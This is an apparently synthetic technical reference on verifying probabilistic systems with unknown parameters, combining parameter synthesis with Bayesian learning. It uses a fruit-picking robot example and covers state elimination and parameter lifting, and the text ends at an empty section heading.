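# Verifying probabilistic systems with unknown parameters: parameter synthesis combined with Bayesian learning from data

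## The problem, the models and the three-part method

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for proving statements about systems that behave partly at random, such as communication protocols, medical devices and robots. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, states a requirement in a formal language, and runs an algorithm that computes whether the model meets the requirement. Most requirements include a number. For example, the probability that a server takes longer than a second to respond should be at most 0.02, or a network should be available at least 98% of the time in the long run. Both examples come from *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), which reviews some 25 years of applications, from airbags and pacemakers to the Bluetooth protocol. The Bluetooth models had more than ten billion states.

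Verification proves a property of the model, and the model contains numbers that somebody has to supply, such as the probability that a radio link drops a packet. If the model's link loses 1% of packets and the real link loses 3%, the proof is still valid for the model but isn't a reliable guide to the real system. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) point out in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that engineers often know fault rates and packet-loss ratios only partly or not at all. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, call exact knowledge of all the probabilities "rarely realistic in practice". The structure of a model (which situations can arise, and which can follow which) is usually easier to get right.

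One approach is to keep the model's structure and leave the doubtful probabilities as unknowns. An algorithm finds which values would make the system acceptable, and recorded runs of the real system show which values are likely. The rest of this section defines each part using a small example and then combines them.

### The fruit-picking robot

The example, adapted from Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, is a robot that picks fruit. The robot first tries to position itself next to a fruit and succeeds with probability a. If positioning fails, the mission ends. Otherwise, the robot tries to pick the fruit and succeeds with probability q. After a failed pick, it starts again from positioning with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives up. The mission must succeed with probability at least 0.8.

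In Gerasimou and Zhao's version, the positioning probability is known (0.9), and the probabilities of a failed pick and of a retry are unknown. In the version used here, a and q are unknown and the retry probability is known. The numbers are made up for this reference and don't describe a real machine.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| positioning | picking | a |
| positioning | failure | 1 − a |
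| picking | success | q |
| picking | deciding | 1 − q |
| deciding | positioning | 1/2 |
| deciding | failure | 1/2 |

With numbers in place of a and q, this table is a **Markov chain**, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each state in one step, which must add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present one, so a robot in the "deciding" state has the same chance of trying again whether it has just failed its first pick or its third.

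### Properties

A **property** is a requirement with a probability bound. Properties are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. The simplest PCTL properties, called reachability properties, state that the system eventually reaches a given kind of state with at least (or at most) a certain probability. The robot's requirement has this form and is written P≥0.8 [F success], where F means "eventually".

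The property is easy to check by hand for particular values, such as a = 0.95 and q = 0.8. The robot succeeds on its first attempt with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.095 it fails the pick, decides to retry, and returns to the start, where its chances are the same as before. The second attempt therefore adds 0.095 × 0.76, about 0.072, and the third adds less than 0.007. The total over all attempts is about 0.84, so this chain satisfies the property.

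PCTL also has "until" properties, in which the system must remain in states of one kind until it reaches a state of another kind. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016), in *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, use the example P≥0.5 (stay U get), which means that, with probability at least one half, the system remains in states labelled "stay" until it reaches one labelled "get". One could require the robot to reach success without ever entering the deciding state, which it does with probability 0.76 at the values above. A "bounded until" adds a limit on the number of steps. Kfoury (2018), in *Probabilistic Computation-Tree Logic (PCTL)*, includes it in the basic syntax. Within five steps, the robot has time for exactly one retry, so it succeeds with probability 0.832.

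### Parameters and the feasible set

A **parametric Markov chain** has the same states and arrows, but some of the probabilities are expressions over unknown parameters, as a and 1 − a are in the table. Choosing a value for every parameter gives one ordinary Markov chain, so a parametric chain stands for infinitely many ordinary ones. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die by repeatedly flipping a fair coin. They replace the fair coin with two coins with unknown biases x and y. The diagram still has 13 states, but it describes a family of dice, nearly all of them unfair.

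The **feasible set** of a property contains all the parameter values for which the chain satisfies it. The robot's feasible set includes a = 0.95, q = 0.8 but not a = 0.95, q = 0.7, where the success probability is only 0.776. **Parameter synthesis** means computing this set. For the robot, it starts from a single formula for the success probability in terms of a and q, which a later section derives.

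Many synthesis algorithms divide the parameter space into **regions**, usually boxes. A region is accepting if all its values satisfy the property, rejecting if none do, and undecided otherwise. For the robot, every box in which a stays below 0.8 is rejecting, whatever q is, since the mission cannot succeed more often than the first positioning does. The box with a at least 0.95 and q at least 0.8 is accepting, because raising either probability cannot make the mission less likely to succeed. A box with a between 0.9 and 1 and q between 0.7 and 0.9 contains values that satisfy the property and values that don't, so an algorithm would have to divide it further.

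Some systems also leave choices open. Suppose the robot's operator, rather than a coin flip, determines what happens after a failed pick. The deciding state then offers two actions, "retry" and "give up", and the model becomes a **parametric Markov decision process**. A rule that picks an action in each state is a **strategy**. At a = 0.95 and q = 0.7, the strategy "always retry" succeeds with probability 0.93 and "always give up" with probability 0.665. Whether the decision process meets the requirement therefore depends on which strategy counts. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) applies the bound to the strategy with the lowest probability, so under its definition the robot fails at these values. This definition is sensible when an environment or a careless operator makes the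 choices, but it is too strict for an engineer who will program them and is therefore interested in the best strategy.

### Traces, prior and posterior

A **trace** is a recorded finite run of the real system. For example, the robot might produce the trace positioning, picking, deciding, positioning, picking, success. Learning depends on how often each transition occurs. Here positioning worked twice out of two attempts, and picking worked once out of two. The robot also retried the one time it had to decide, but the model already fixes the probability of retrying at 1/2, so this observation changes nothing.

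The **prior** is a probability distribution over the parameter values before the data are taken into account, and the **posterior** is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each value by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that q can only be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, each with prior weight 1/4, and that eighteen of the robot's twenty picks succeed. For each q, the probability of this result is proportional to q¹⁸ × (1 − q)². After rescaling, q = 0.9 has weight 0.63 and q = 0.6 has less than 0.01. In practice q can be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior and posterior are smooth curves instead of four weights.

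### The method

The method has three parts. Parameter synthesis takes the parametric model and the property and produces the feasible set. Bayesian updating takes the prior and the traces and produces the posterior. The last part adds up the posterior weight that falls inside the feasible set, and the total is the **confidence** that the real system satisfies the property. In symbols, with θ for the parameters (for the robot, the pair a and q) and D for the data,

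confidence = ∫ f(θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where p(θ | D) is the posterior and f(θ) is 1 if θ lies in the feasible set and 0 if it does not. The integral runs over all possible parameter values.

The four-value example shows the whole calculation if a is, for the moment, known to be 0.95.

| q | Prior | Posterior after 18 good picks in 20 | Mission success probability | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
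| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.704 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.776 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.302 | 0.840 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.630 | 0.898 | yes |

Before the data the confidence was 0.5, since two of the four values are feasible. Afterwards it is 0.302 + 0.630, or about 0.93.

The 0.8 in the requirement is the share of missions that should succeed in the long run, whereas the 0.93 is the engineer's confidence that the robot meets that requirement. Recording more missions does not change the 0.8, but it normally moves the 0.93 towards 0 or 1, unless the true values of a and q lie on the boundary of the feasible set.

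The first two parts do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, as Polgreen and colleagues note in the 2016 paper. The synthesis can take the most computation, but it uses no data, so an engineer who receives another hundred traces only has to redo the update and the sum.

The method assumes that some value of the parameters describes the real system. Salamati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020) state this as their first assumption in *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*. The assumption fails if a robot's gripper bruises the fruit on the first try and makes the second pick harder, because no single q is then right for both picks. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it cannot be detected from the confidence figure alone.

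Statistical model checking, an older way to verify a system from recorded runs, tests each whole trace against the property and discards any trace that stops before the outcome is clear. The three-part method counts individual transitions instead, so a robot run that stops just after a failed pick still provides evidence about both a and q.

### Where the method comes from

Parameter synthesis and Bayesian learning of model parameters were each developed before they were combined. In 2005, Daws published a symbolic technique for model checking Markov chains with unknown probabilities. Gerasimou and Zhao credit KAMI, a 2009 framework by Epifani and co-workers, with introducing Bayesian learning for such probabilities. KAMI kept a software model up to date while the software was running.

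Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate, who came from control engineering, combined parameter synthesis with Bayesian learning for a rather different kind of system in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015). Their models were linear equations over continuous quantities, like those engineers use for the temperature in a building. The unknowns were coefficients in the equations, and the data were noisy measurements of the output. The property was typically safety, meaning that the output must stay within certain limits, for a fixed time or forever. They defined the confidence as the integral above. Their version of f can also take values between 0 and 1, which covers systems that behave randomly, where a model satisfies the property only with some probability.

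They also noted that, unlike testing, the method does not require experiments under the conditions of interest. An engineer can excite the system with a convenient input signal, learn the coefficients, and then verify the behaviour under every input the environment might produce. A journal version appeared in *Automatica* in 2017, and the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites it.

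In a 2016 paper with Polgreen and Wijesuriya, Abate and Haesaert extended the idea to Markov chains. When each unknown probability is a separate parameter, the Bayesian update on a finite chain reduces to counting transitions. Most of the paper's new technical work deals with the harder case where a transition probability is a weighted sum of several parameters. The paper also includes the first comparison with statistical model checking, which needed roughly ten times as much data on a small example.

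The same four researchers extended the method to decision processes in 2017. In these models the engineer can choose informative actions, and most of the paper is about choosing the ones that will move the confidence furthest from one half. Salamati and colleagues later returned to linear systems and included random disturbances inside the system as well as noise in the measurements. They defined f with a threshold, as in the robot example, so that f is 1 when the model satisfies the property with at least the required probability and 0 otherwise.

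## Writing the model: what is unknown, what is shared, what is fixed

The fruit-picking robot's model fixes the retry probability at 1/2, treats a and q as unknown, and uses the same q for the first pick and every later one. These choices still need to be justified. Parameter synthesis and Bayesian updating don't test them, so a mistake in the model also affects the resulting confidence.

### Constants and parameters

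*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) models a tele-assistance system that monitors a chronically ill patient at home and calls outside services when the readings look abnormal. The parameters are the success probabilities of the medical analysis, pharmacy and alarm services, which nobody has tested yet. The paper treats the other probabilities, such as how often patients press the panic button, as constants, on the grounds that engineers already know from earlier deployments how people use the system.

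Fixing a parameter as a constant has the same effect as giving it a prior that puts all its weight on one value, so data cannot change it. It makes sense to fix the retry probability at 1/2 if the robot's software flips a simulated coin, but not if 1/2 is somebody's impression of how often operators retry.

A quick way to test a constant is to vary it within its plausible range and see whether the verdict changes. With a = 0.95 and q = 0.75, the mission succeeds with probability 0.81 if the robot retries half the time, but only 0.77 if it retries 30% of the time. An engineer who can't rule out the lower retry probability should make the retry probability a third parameter. *PRESTO* (2022) uses symbols for all three probabilities in an earlier model of the same robot with the same 0.8 requirement. However, each added parameter adds a dimension to the feasible set and needs its own data.

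### Shared parameters

An engineer who gives two transitions the same parameter claims that their probabilities are exactly equal. Schnitzer and colleagues list typical reasons for doing so: a common failure probability, a shared reliability, or an environmental condition that affects many transitions at once. The engineer can then pool the counts for the two transitions, so data about one also helps estimate the other.

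The best reason to share a parameter is a common mechanism, such as the same gripper running the same software on the same kind of fruit. Counting first and second picks separately can provide evidence against sharing, but this takes many missions. At a = 0.95 and q = 0.8, about 9% of missions include a second pick, so it takes some 220 missions to see twenty of them. Suppose only ten of those twenty succeeded, against 80% of first picks. If both picks had the same success probability, a gap that large would appear less than once in a hundred times. Fourteen successes would be weak evidence either way.

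It is often easier to check how much the claim matters. If later picks had their own success probability of only 0.5, the mission probability would fall from 0.84 to 0.82, which still meets the requirement. The same mistake could change the verdict for parameter values closer to the boundary of the feasible set.

Sharing also makes the feasible set harder to compute. In the robot example, raising a or q always helps. In the Knuth–Yao die from the previous section, each coin appears at several points, and a bias that helps at one can hurt at another. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the probability of rolling a two. If the second coin is fair, the formula reduces to x(1 − x)/(2 − x), which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 and peaks at about 0.17 in between, so checking only the two ends of a range is not enough.

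### Basic, linear and polynomial expressions

A model has a **basic** parameterisation if each unknown probability is either a parameter or one minus a parameter. It has a **linear** parameterisation if each unknown probability is a weighted sum of parameters with known weights, possibly plus a constant. In the Mars-rover example of Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller talks to the rover over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position. A **polynomial** parameterisation also allows products and powers of parameters.

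The robot's pick could take any of these forms. Suppose 70% of the fruit is ripe, and a pick succeeds with probability r on ripe fruit and u on unripe fruit. If the log doesn't record ripeness, the model gives each pick a success probability of 0.7r + 0.3u. If instead the gripper has two fingers that must both close, each independently with probability c, the pick succeeds with probability c².

| Kind | Example | Computing the feasible set | Updating on traces |
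|---|---|---|---|
| basic | q | all the usual algorithms apply | count successes and failures |
| linear | 0.7r + 0.3u | all the usual algorithms apply | the separate counts for r and u are missing, so the update must average over them |
| polynomial | c² | exact methods apply, but some faster ones don't | no simple counting rule in general |

One of the faster methods is parameter lifting, which the next section explains. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), an earlier paper with the same main title, proves it correct for multi-affine polynomials, in which no parameter has a power above one. The expression c² is not multi-affine. Adding a state "one finger closed" removes the square, because the pick then takes two steps with probability c each. This also makes the update simple, provided the log shows which finger failed.

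Polgreen and colleagues use the same method for linear expressions in their 2017 paper. They split a transition such as 0.7r + 0.3u into extra steps with basic probabilities, then treat the counts for those steps as random quantities with a known total. They consider only linear models because the splitting requires linearity.

Splitting the parameter into r and u adds no information to the data, because mixed picks only let us estimate the total 0.7r + 0.3u. A total of 0.8 fits r = u = 0.8, but also r = 0.95 and u = 0.45. This doesn't matter for the mission requirement, which depends only on the total, but the result for a requirement about unripe fruit would depend heavily on the prior.

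### Values that break the model

A parametric model is **well-formed** if, for every allowed parameter value, each probability lies between 0 and 1 and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. Basic parameters between 0 and 1 always meet these conditions. But if a pick can succeed, drop the fruit or miss it, with probabilities q, d and 1 − q − d, then q = 0.7 and d = 0.5 give a miss probability of −0.2. The allowed values of q and d form a triangle, whereas most synthesis algorithms work on boxes.

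Redefining d as the share of failures that are drops fixes this. The probabilities become q, (1 − q)d and (1 − q)(1 − d), which are valid everywhere in the box. Linear expressions can be tested by checking that the expressions on the transitions leaving each state add up to 1 and that none of them is negative at any corner of the box. Checking the corners is enough because linear expressions take their extreme values there.

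A parameter value is **graph-preserving** if no transition in the model vanishes at that value. The value q = 1 is not graph-preserving because it removes the transition from "picking" to "deciding". This matters because synthesis algorithms usually work out once, from the graph alone, which states can reach the target, then reuse the answer for a whole region of parameter values.

The result can also jump when an arrow's probability reaches 0 and the arrow disappears. Suppose the robot has to wait for the wind to drop before its first move, and the wind drops in any given minute with probability w. The mission succeeds with probability 0.84 for every w above 0, however small, because the wind eventually drops. At w = 0 the robot waits forever, so the probability of success is 0.

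The usual solution is to keep parameters strictly between 0 and 1. Under a smooth prior this does not affect the result, because any single value, such as w = 0, has probability zero. However, it assumes that every transition in the model is possible in the real system. Schnitzer and colleagues note that interval-based methods often make the same assumption and replace a lower bound of 0 with a tiny positive number. An engineer who seriously doubts that a transition is possible should write two models, one with the transition and one without, and compare them.

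### Models with actions

When the operator decides what happens after a failed pick, the choice of strategy can matter far more than any remaining uncertainty about q. At a = 0.95, the mission meets the 0.8 bound if q is at least 0.84 under "always give up", 0.74 with the coin-flipping robot, and 0.21 under "always retry".

Polgreen and colleagues' definition uses the lowest probability over all strategies for both lower and upper bounds. This is the worst case for a lower bound such as "succeed with probability at least 0.8", but the best case for an upper bound.

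Suppose a = 0.95 and q = 0.7. The requirement "fail with probability at most 0.2" should be equivalent to the original one, since every mission ends in success or failure. Always giving up fails with probability 0.335, and always retrying fails with probability 0.07. Checking the minimum would let the robot pass, although it fails the original version. A worst-case reading should therefore use the maximum for upper bounds. Junges and colleagues use separate symbols for "demonic" satisfaction, which must hold under every strategy, and "angelic" satisfaction, which needs only one strategy that meets the requirement. Engineers who will program the choices themselves can fix the strategy and verify an ordinary parametric chain.

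Polgreen and colleagues choose the data-collection strategy for the information it yields, and it need not resemble the worst strategy. At the values above, always retrying gives about 1.33 picks per mission and always giving up gives 0.95, so the experimenter should retry even if the verdict concerns an operator who never does. This is legitimate as long as the outcome of an action depends only on the recorded state and the action. If operators retry only when a fruit looks easy, and nobody records how it looked, the traces will overstate the success rate of second picks.

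### Learned components

Many robots use a neural network to interpret camera images. Engineers have the network's exact weights but can't derive from them how often it will misread an image from a real orchard, so they usually treat it as a black box. They sort the situations it will meet into types, run it on test images of each type, and record how often it gives each answer. The results form a **confusion matrix**, a table of true situations against reported ones, and its rows give the transition probabilities.

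Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from a camera image. They split the test images by lighting and found that the network estimated the heading correctly 91.25% of the time in bright images but only 53.87% in dark ones. They combined the matrix for each lighting condition with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement, then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps. These probabilities are worst cases over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is exactly on course with probability at least 0.9.

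| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |
| one matrix from all the images | 0.307 |

The single matrix overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. With this matrix, the model behaves as if the lighting were redrawn at every time step. Watson and colleagues use the observed frequencies as if they were exact. In the three-part method, each row would have its own parameters, and the labelled test images would update them.

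One parameter per type may not be enough. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that must detect an obstacle and brake. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and estimate a detection probability for each. In their simulated detector, the probability is about 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, so a single number for a bin covering that range is wrong at both ends. They therefore calculate an interval for each bin and widen it by an estimate of how much detection varies inside the bin. In the simulation, the widened model's range for the car's safety probability contained the true value at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. The drawback of narrow bins is that each contains fewer test images.

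Some recent methods learn the whole system. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits Markov chains to recorded runs of language-model agents, which plan, call software tools and retry until they finish a task or fail. TraceToChain groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and estimates the transition probabilities from counts. For one agent design, it estimated a probability of 0.064 that a tool call leads directly to success, with a 95% credible interval from 0.039 to 0.094. For a retry, the estimate was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

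The evaluation fitted chains for seven agent designs on half of the runs and compared them with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. But these runs came from a simulator with a known random process, so the test checks the fitting, not whether real agents behave like Markov chains. The states also come from clustering, whereas the robot's states come from its design. A confidence computed from such a chain does not account for doubt about whether the clusters are right.

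### What the box assumes

Treating a network as a box assumes that its errors are independent given the state. This often fails, because the cause of an error is usually still present a second later. Suppose the robot uses a network to locate each fruit, leaves cover one fruit in five, and the network always misplaces covered fruit and always finds the rest. A bench test with one attempt per fruit gives q = 0.8, and the model predicts a mission success probability of 0.84 at a = 0.95. In the orchard, every retry is on a covered fruit and fails again, so the true probability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the robot misses its requirement.

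Traces of whole missions work better here because their counts include the failed retries. They give q ≈ 0.68, from which the model correctly predicts 0.76. But this prediction holds only while the retry rule stays the same. If the operator switches to always retrying, the model predicts 0.93, while the true figure is still 0.76. Data from one strategy can therefore be relied on to predict another only if the errors are independent given the state. Comparing first and second attempts at the same fruit tests this. If the errors are not independent, their cause can be added to the state, with separate parameters for covered and uncovered fruit, as Watson and colleagues did for lighting.

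The other assumption is that the system will be used in situations like those it was tested in. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, quantify how well this assumption holds. They estimate intervals for a vision system's error probabilities in one environment and verify safety for every value in the intervals. They then collect data in a new environment, compute a posterior for the error probabilities in each state, and measure how much of the posterior probability lies inside the original intervals.

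They recommend summarising the states by the median, since states with little data would drag down the minimum. But the median can hide a serious change in a few dangerous states, and their formal guarantee applies to their most conservative version. For the robot, an engineer could keep a separate tally for each orchard and season before trusting a single q for all of them.

After the network is retrained, the old perception counts no longer apply because they describe the previous network. The gripper's counts remain valid. Alasmari and colleagues make the same distinction for software updates, reusing observations of unchanged components and testing mainly the new ones.

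## Computing which parameter values satisfy the requirement

For a small model such as the robot's, one formula determines the whole feasible set. For larger models the formula can become too long to use, so most tools divide the parameter space into boxes and classify each box as accepting, rejecting or undecided.

### A formula for the robot

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that the mission eventually succeeds from the "positioning", "picking" and "deciding" states. Each one is an average over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

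x₁ = a·x₂

x₂ = q + (1 − q)·x₃

x₃ = x₁/2

Putting the expressions for x₂ and x₃ into the top line gives x₁ = aq + x₁·a(1 − q)/2, and solving for x₁ gives

success probability = aq / (1 − a(1 − q)/2)

The numerator is the chance of succeeding on a single attempt, and a(1 − q)/2 is the chance of returning to the start to try again. At a = 0.95 and q = 0.8 the formula gives 0.76/0.905, or about 0.84, the same as adding up the probabilities of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, and so on.

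The mission meets its requirement if this fraction is at least 0.8. The denominator is never below 1/2, so we can multiply both sides by it and rearrange:

a(0.6q + 0.4) ≥ 0.8, or equivalently a ≥ 4/(3q + 2)

This is the feasible set. A robot that never fails a pick needs a ≥ 0.8, and one that always positions itself correctly needs q ≥ 2/3. The boundary between these two points is curved. At q = 0.8, a straight boundary would require a ≥ 0.92, but the true requirement is only a ≥ 0.909. The area of the set is 1/3 − (4/3)·ln(5/4), or about 3.6% of the unit square.

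The same steps work if the operator chooses what happens after a failed pick, with one formula for each strategy.

| After a failed pick | Feasible set | Share of the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| always give up | a ≥ 0.8/q | 2.1% |
| retry half the time | a ≥ 4/(3q + 2) | 3.6% |
| always retry | a ≥ 4/(q + 4) | 10.7% |

The bottom row has one exception. The values a = 1 and q = 0 satisfy the inequality, but a robot with these values would retry forever and never succeed, and the original formula becomes 0/0. The graph-preserving condition rules out such values.

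### State elimination

Tools derive the same formula by removing states from the diagram one at a time, a method that goes back to Daws's symbolic technique. To remove a state, the algorithm takes each pair of incoming and outgoing transitions and adds a direct transition whose probability is the product of their probabilities.

Removing "deciding" from the robot's model gives "picking" a transition back to "positioning" with probability (1 − q)/2 and another to "failure" with the same probability. Removing "picking" then leaves only "positioning", which leads to "success" with probability aq, to "failure" with probability 1 − a + a(1 − q)/2, and back to itself with probability a(1 − q)/2. The robot cannot stay in this loop forever, so the algorithm deletes the loop and divides the other two probabilities by 1 − a(1 − q)/2. The transition to "success" then has probability aq / (1 − a(1 −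 q)/2), which is the formula for the robot's overall probability of success.

Junges and colleagues show that this uses the same arithmetic as solving the linear equations by Gaussian elimination. Checking properties with a limit on the number of steps requires no division, because the algorithm multiplies out the transition probabilities once per step. For example, the robot's probability of succeeding within five steps is aq + aq·a(1 − q)/2.

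Every removal multiplies and adds expressions, and every loop turns them into fractions. Cancelling common factors can shorten the fractions, but finding these factors is slow when there are several parameters. Junges and colleagues measured how large the formulas became on standard test models, trying 18 variants of the computation on each model with a limit of one hour.

| Model | Parameters | States | Highest power | Terms in the numerator | Variants that finished | Fastest time |
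|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token ring, 7 computers | 1 | 129 | 30 | 29 | 11 | 0.4 s |
| token ring, 9 computers | 1 | 513 | 152 | 151 | 8 | 114 s |
| redundant circuit | 2 | 1,697,732 | 330 | 10,260 | 1 | 3,031 s |
| wireless scheduler | 52 | 392 | 1 | 1,377 | 16 | 0.1 s |

In the token ring, each computer that holds a token passes it on with the same probability p, and the formula gives the expected time until only one token is left. The model has only this one parameter, but p appears throughout and its powers build up quickly. The scheduler has 52 parameters, but none is raised to a power above one, so its formula is easy to compute. The order of removal also matters. With seven computers in the ring, seven variants ran out of time, and most of the rest took less than a second.

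PARAM, an early tool built for parametric models, and PRISM, a general probabilistic model checker, compute these formulas. Storm, a newer model checker, computes them by state elimination or Gaussian elimination and also implements the box methods described below. PROPhESY is a Python toolbox that uses Storm and external constraint solvers to divide the parameter space. A formula is useful even if another method finds the feasible set, because its derivatives show which parameter matters most when choosing what data to collect next.

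### Dividing the space into boxes

The robot's success probability, a(0.6q + 0.4), rises with both a and q, so its lowest value in a box is at the lower corner and its highest is at the upper corner. In the box where a and q both lie between 0.9 and 1, the lowest value is 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846, at a = q = 0.9. This is above 0.8, so the box is accepting.

The box with both parameters between 0.8 and 0.9 is undecided, because the same expression ranges from 0.704 to 0.846 over it. If we cut the box into quarters, the two with a below 0.85 are rejecting, one of them narrowly, because the expression reaches 0.799 there. The two with a above 0.85 each contain both satisfying and violating parameter values, so they need another cut.

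Cutting the parameter space into smaller boxes never classifies all of it, because some boxes always straddle the curved edge of the feasible set. Synthesis tools therefore stop once they have classified a chosen share of the space, often 95%. This share can be misleading when the feasible set is small, as the robot example shows.

| Side of each box | Accepting | Rejecting | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
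| 0.1 | 1 of 100 | 93 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 332 of 10,000 | 9,614 | 54 |

The coarse grid classifies 94% of the square but finds little more than a quarter of the feasible set, while the fine grid classifies 99.5% and finds 93%. The posterior probability of the undecided boxes is the gap between the lowest and highest possible confidence, so it makes sense to use the smallest boxes where the posterior is concentrated.

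Real tools choose where to cut the parameter space instead of using a uniform grid. PROPhESY first checks a few individual points with an ordinary model checker. A box that contains one point that satisfies the requirement and one that violates it cannot be accepting or rejecting, so the tool cuts it without attempting a proof. If all the checked points in a box give the same result, the tool tries to prove that result for the whole box. A failed proof sometimes supplies a new point with the opposite result, which shows where to cut.

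In most models, the success probability doesn't rise steadily in every parameter as the robot's does, so the proof needs a method that covers infinitely many points. One option is a constraint solver, a program that determines whether any real numbers satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. For the robot, the solver looks for values of a and q inside the box that make the success probability less than 0.8. If it proves that none exist, the box is accepting. The engineer can give the solver either the finished formula or the original equations for x₁, x₂ and x₃. Using the equations avoids computing the formula but adds one unknown per state, which soon becomes too many for a solver.

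### Parameter lifting

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced **parameter lifting**, which avoids both the formula and the solver. The method bounds the success probability over a box as follows.

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameters, even if several states share a parameter in the original model.
2. Keep only the lowest and highest value of each copy.
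3. Treat the choice between these values as a choice of action. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no unknowns.
4. Compute the lowest and highest success probability over all strategies with a standard model checker.

For a requirement of "at least 0.8", the box is accepting if the lowest probability is at least 0.8 and rejecting if the highest is below 0.8. Otherwise the box stays undecided and the algorithm splits it.

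Using only the end values is enough because each copy of a parameter now appears at a single state. With everything else fixed, the success probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in that copy. Such a fraction either never falls or never rises as the copy's value grows, so its minimum and maximum are at the ends of the range.

Suppose the robot's parameters a and q both range from 0.8 to 0.9. After lifting, a strategy chooses a = 0.8 or 0.9 in the "positioning" state and q = 0.8 or 0.9 in the "picking" state. The four strategies succeed with probabilities 0.696, 0.750, 0.791 and 0.848, so the bounds are 0.696 and 0.848. These bounds are exact because a and q each appear at only one state. The robot may visit either state several times, but the strategy uses the same value every time.

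Lifting is less accurate when two states share a parameter and a high value is best in one but a low value in the other. The standard example is a chain that tosses the same coin twice and succeeds if it lands heads and then tails. If p is the probability of heads, the chain succeeds with probability p(1 − p). When p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, lifting uses p = 0.7 for the first toss, to make heads likely, and p = 0.3 for the second, to make tails likely. Its upper bound is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, although the true maximum is 0.25.

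The bounds can be exact even when states share a parameter. If the robot's model had separate states for first and later picks, both with probability q, the lowest value of q would be the worst in both states, so the bounds would still be exact.

Smaller boxes reduce the error, because they leave less room for the two copies to differ.

| Equal boxes between 0.3 and 0.7 | Highest upper bound in any box |
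|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.275 |

Near p = 0.5, halving the box halves the amount by which the bound exceeds 0.25. To prove that the chain succeeds with probability at most 0.26, the algorithm needs 16 boxes if it splits only the boxes where the bound is still too high. This takes little computation with one parameter, but with ten parameters, halving every side just once gives 1,024 boxes.

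Lifting extends to decision processes. If the requirement must hold under every strategy, the parameter values and the original actions are both chosen to violate it, and the result is still an ordinary decision process. If it is enough that some strategy meets the requirement, the result is a game in which one player picks actions and the other picks parameter values. The game adds another error because it requires a single strategy to work across the whole box, although a different strategy for each parameter value would be acceptable. This error also disappears as the boxes shrink.

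The 2016 paper reported that lifting was much faster than the older tools. On a 104,512-state model of an anonymity protocol, lifting classified 95% of the space in 6 seconds, while PRISM took 2,038 seconds. PRISM and PARAM also divided the space using a heuristic that could classify a box wrongly.

Comparisons with constraint solvers are closer. For one box of the seven-computer token ring, lifting gave an answer in a hundredth of a second, while both solver methods failed to finish in two minutes. For another box of the same model, lifting could not decide, and a solver proved the box rejecting in 53 seconds. With five computers, lifting classified 64% of the range of p within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour, while the solvers classified 99% in 15 seconds. Lifting gives each state its own copy of p, which does the most harm in models like the ring, where all the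 states share p. For the redundant circuit with 1.7 million states, lifting covered 98% of the space in about half an hour, and the solver methods covered none of it.

*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies lifting to models with random delays, for requirements with a deadline. It cuts time into short steps, which gives a parametric decision process. This conversion can merge several transitions that share a parameter, and the extremes may then no longer be at the corners of the box. The paper adds auxiliary parameters to bring the extremes back to the corners.

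### Generalised parameter lifting

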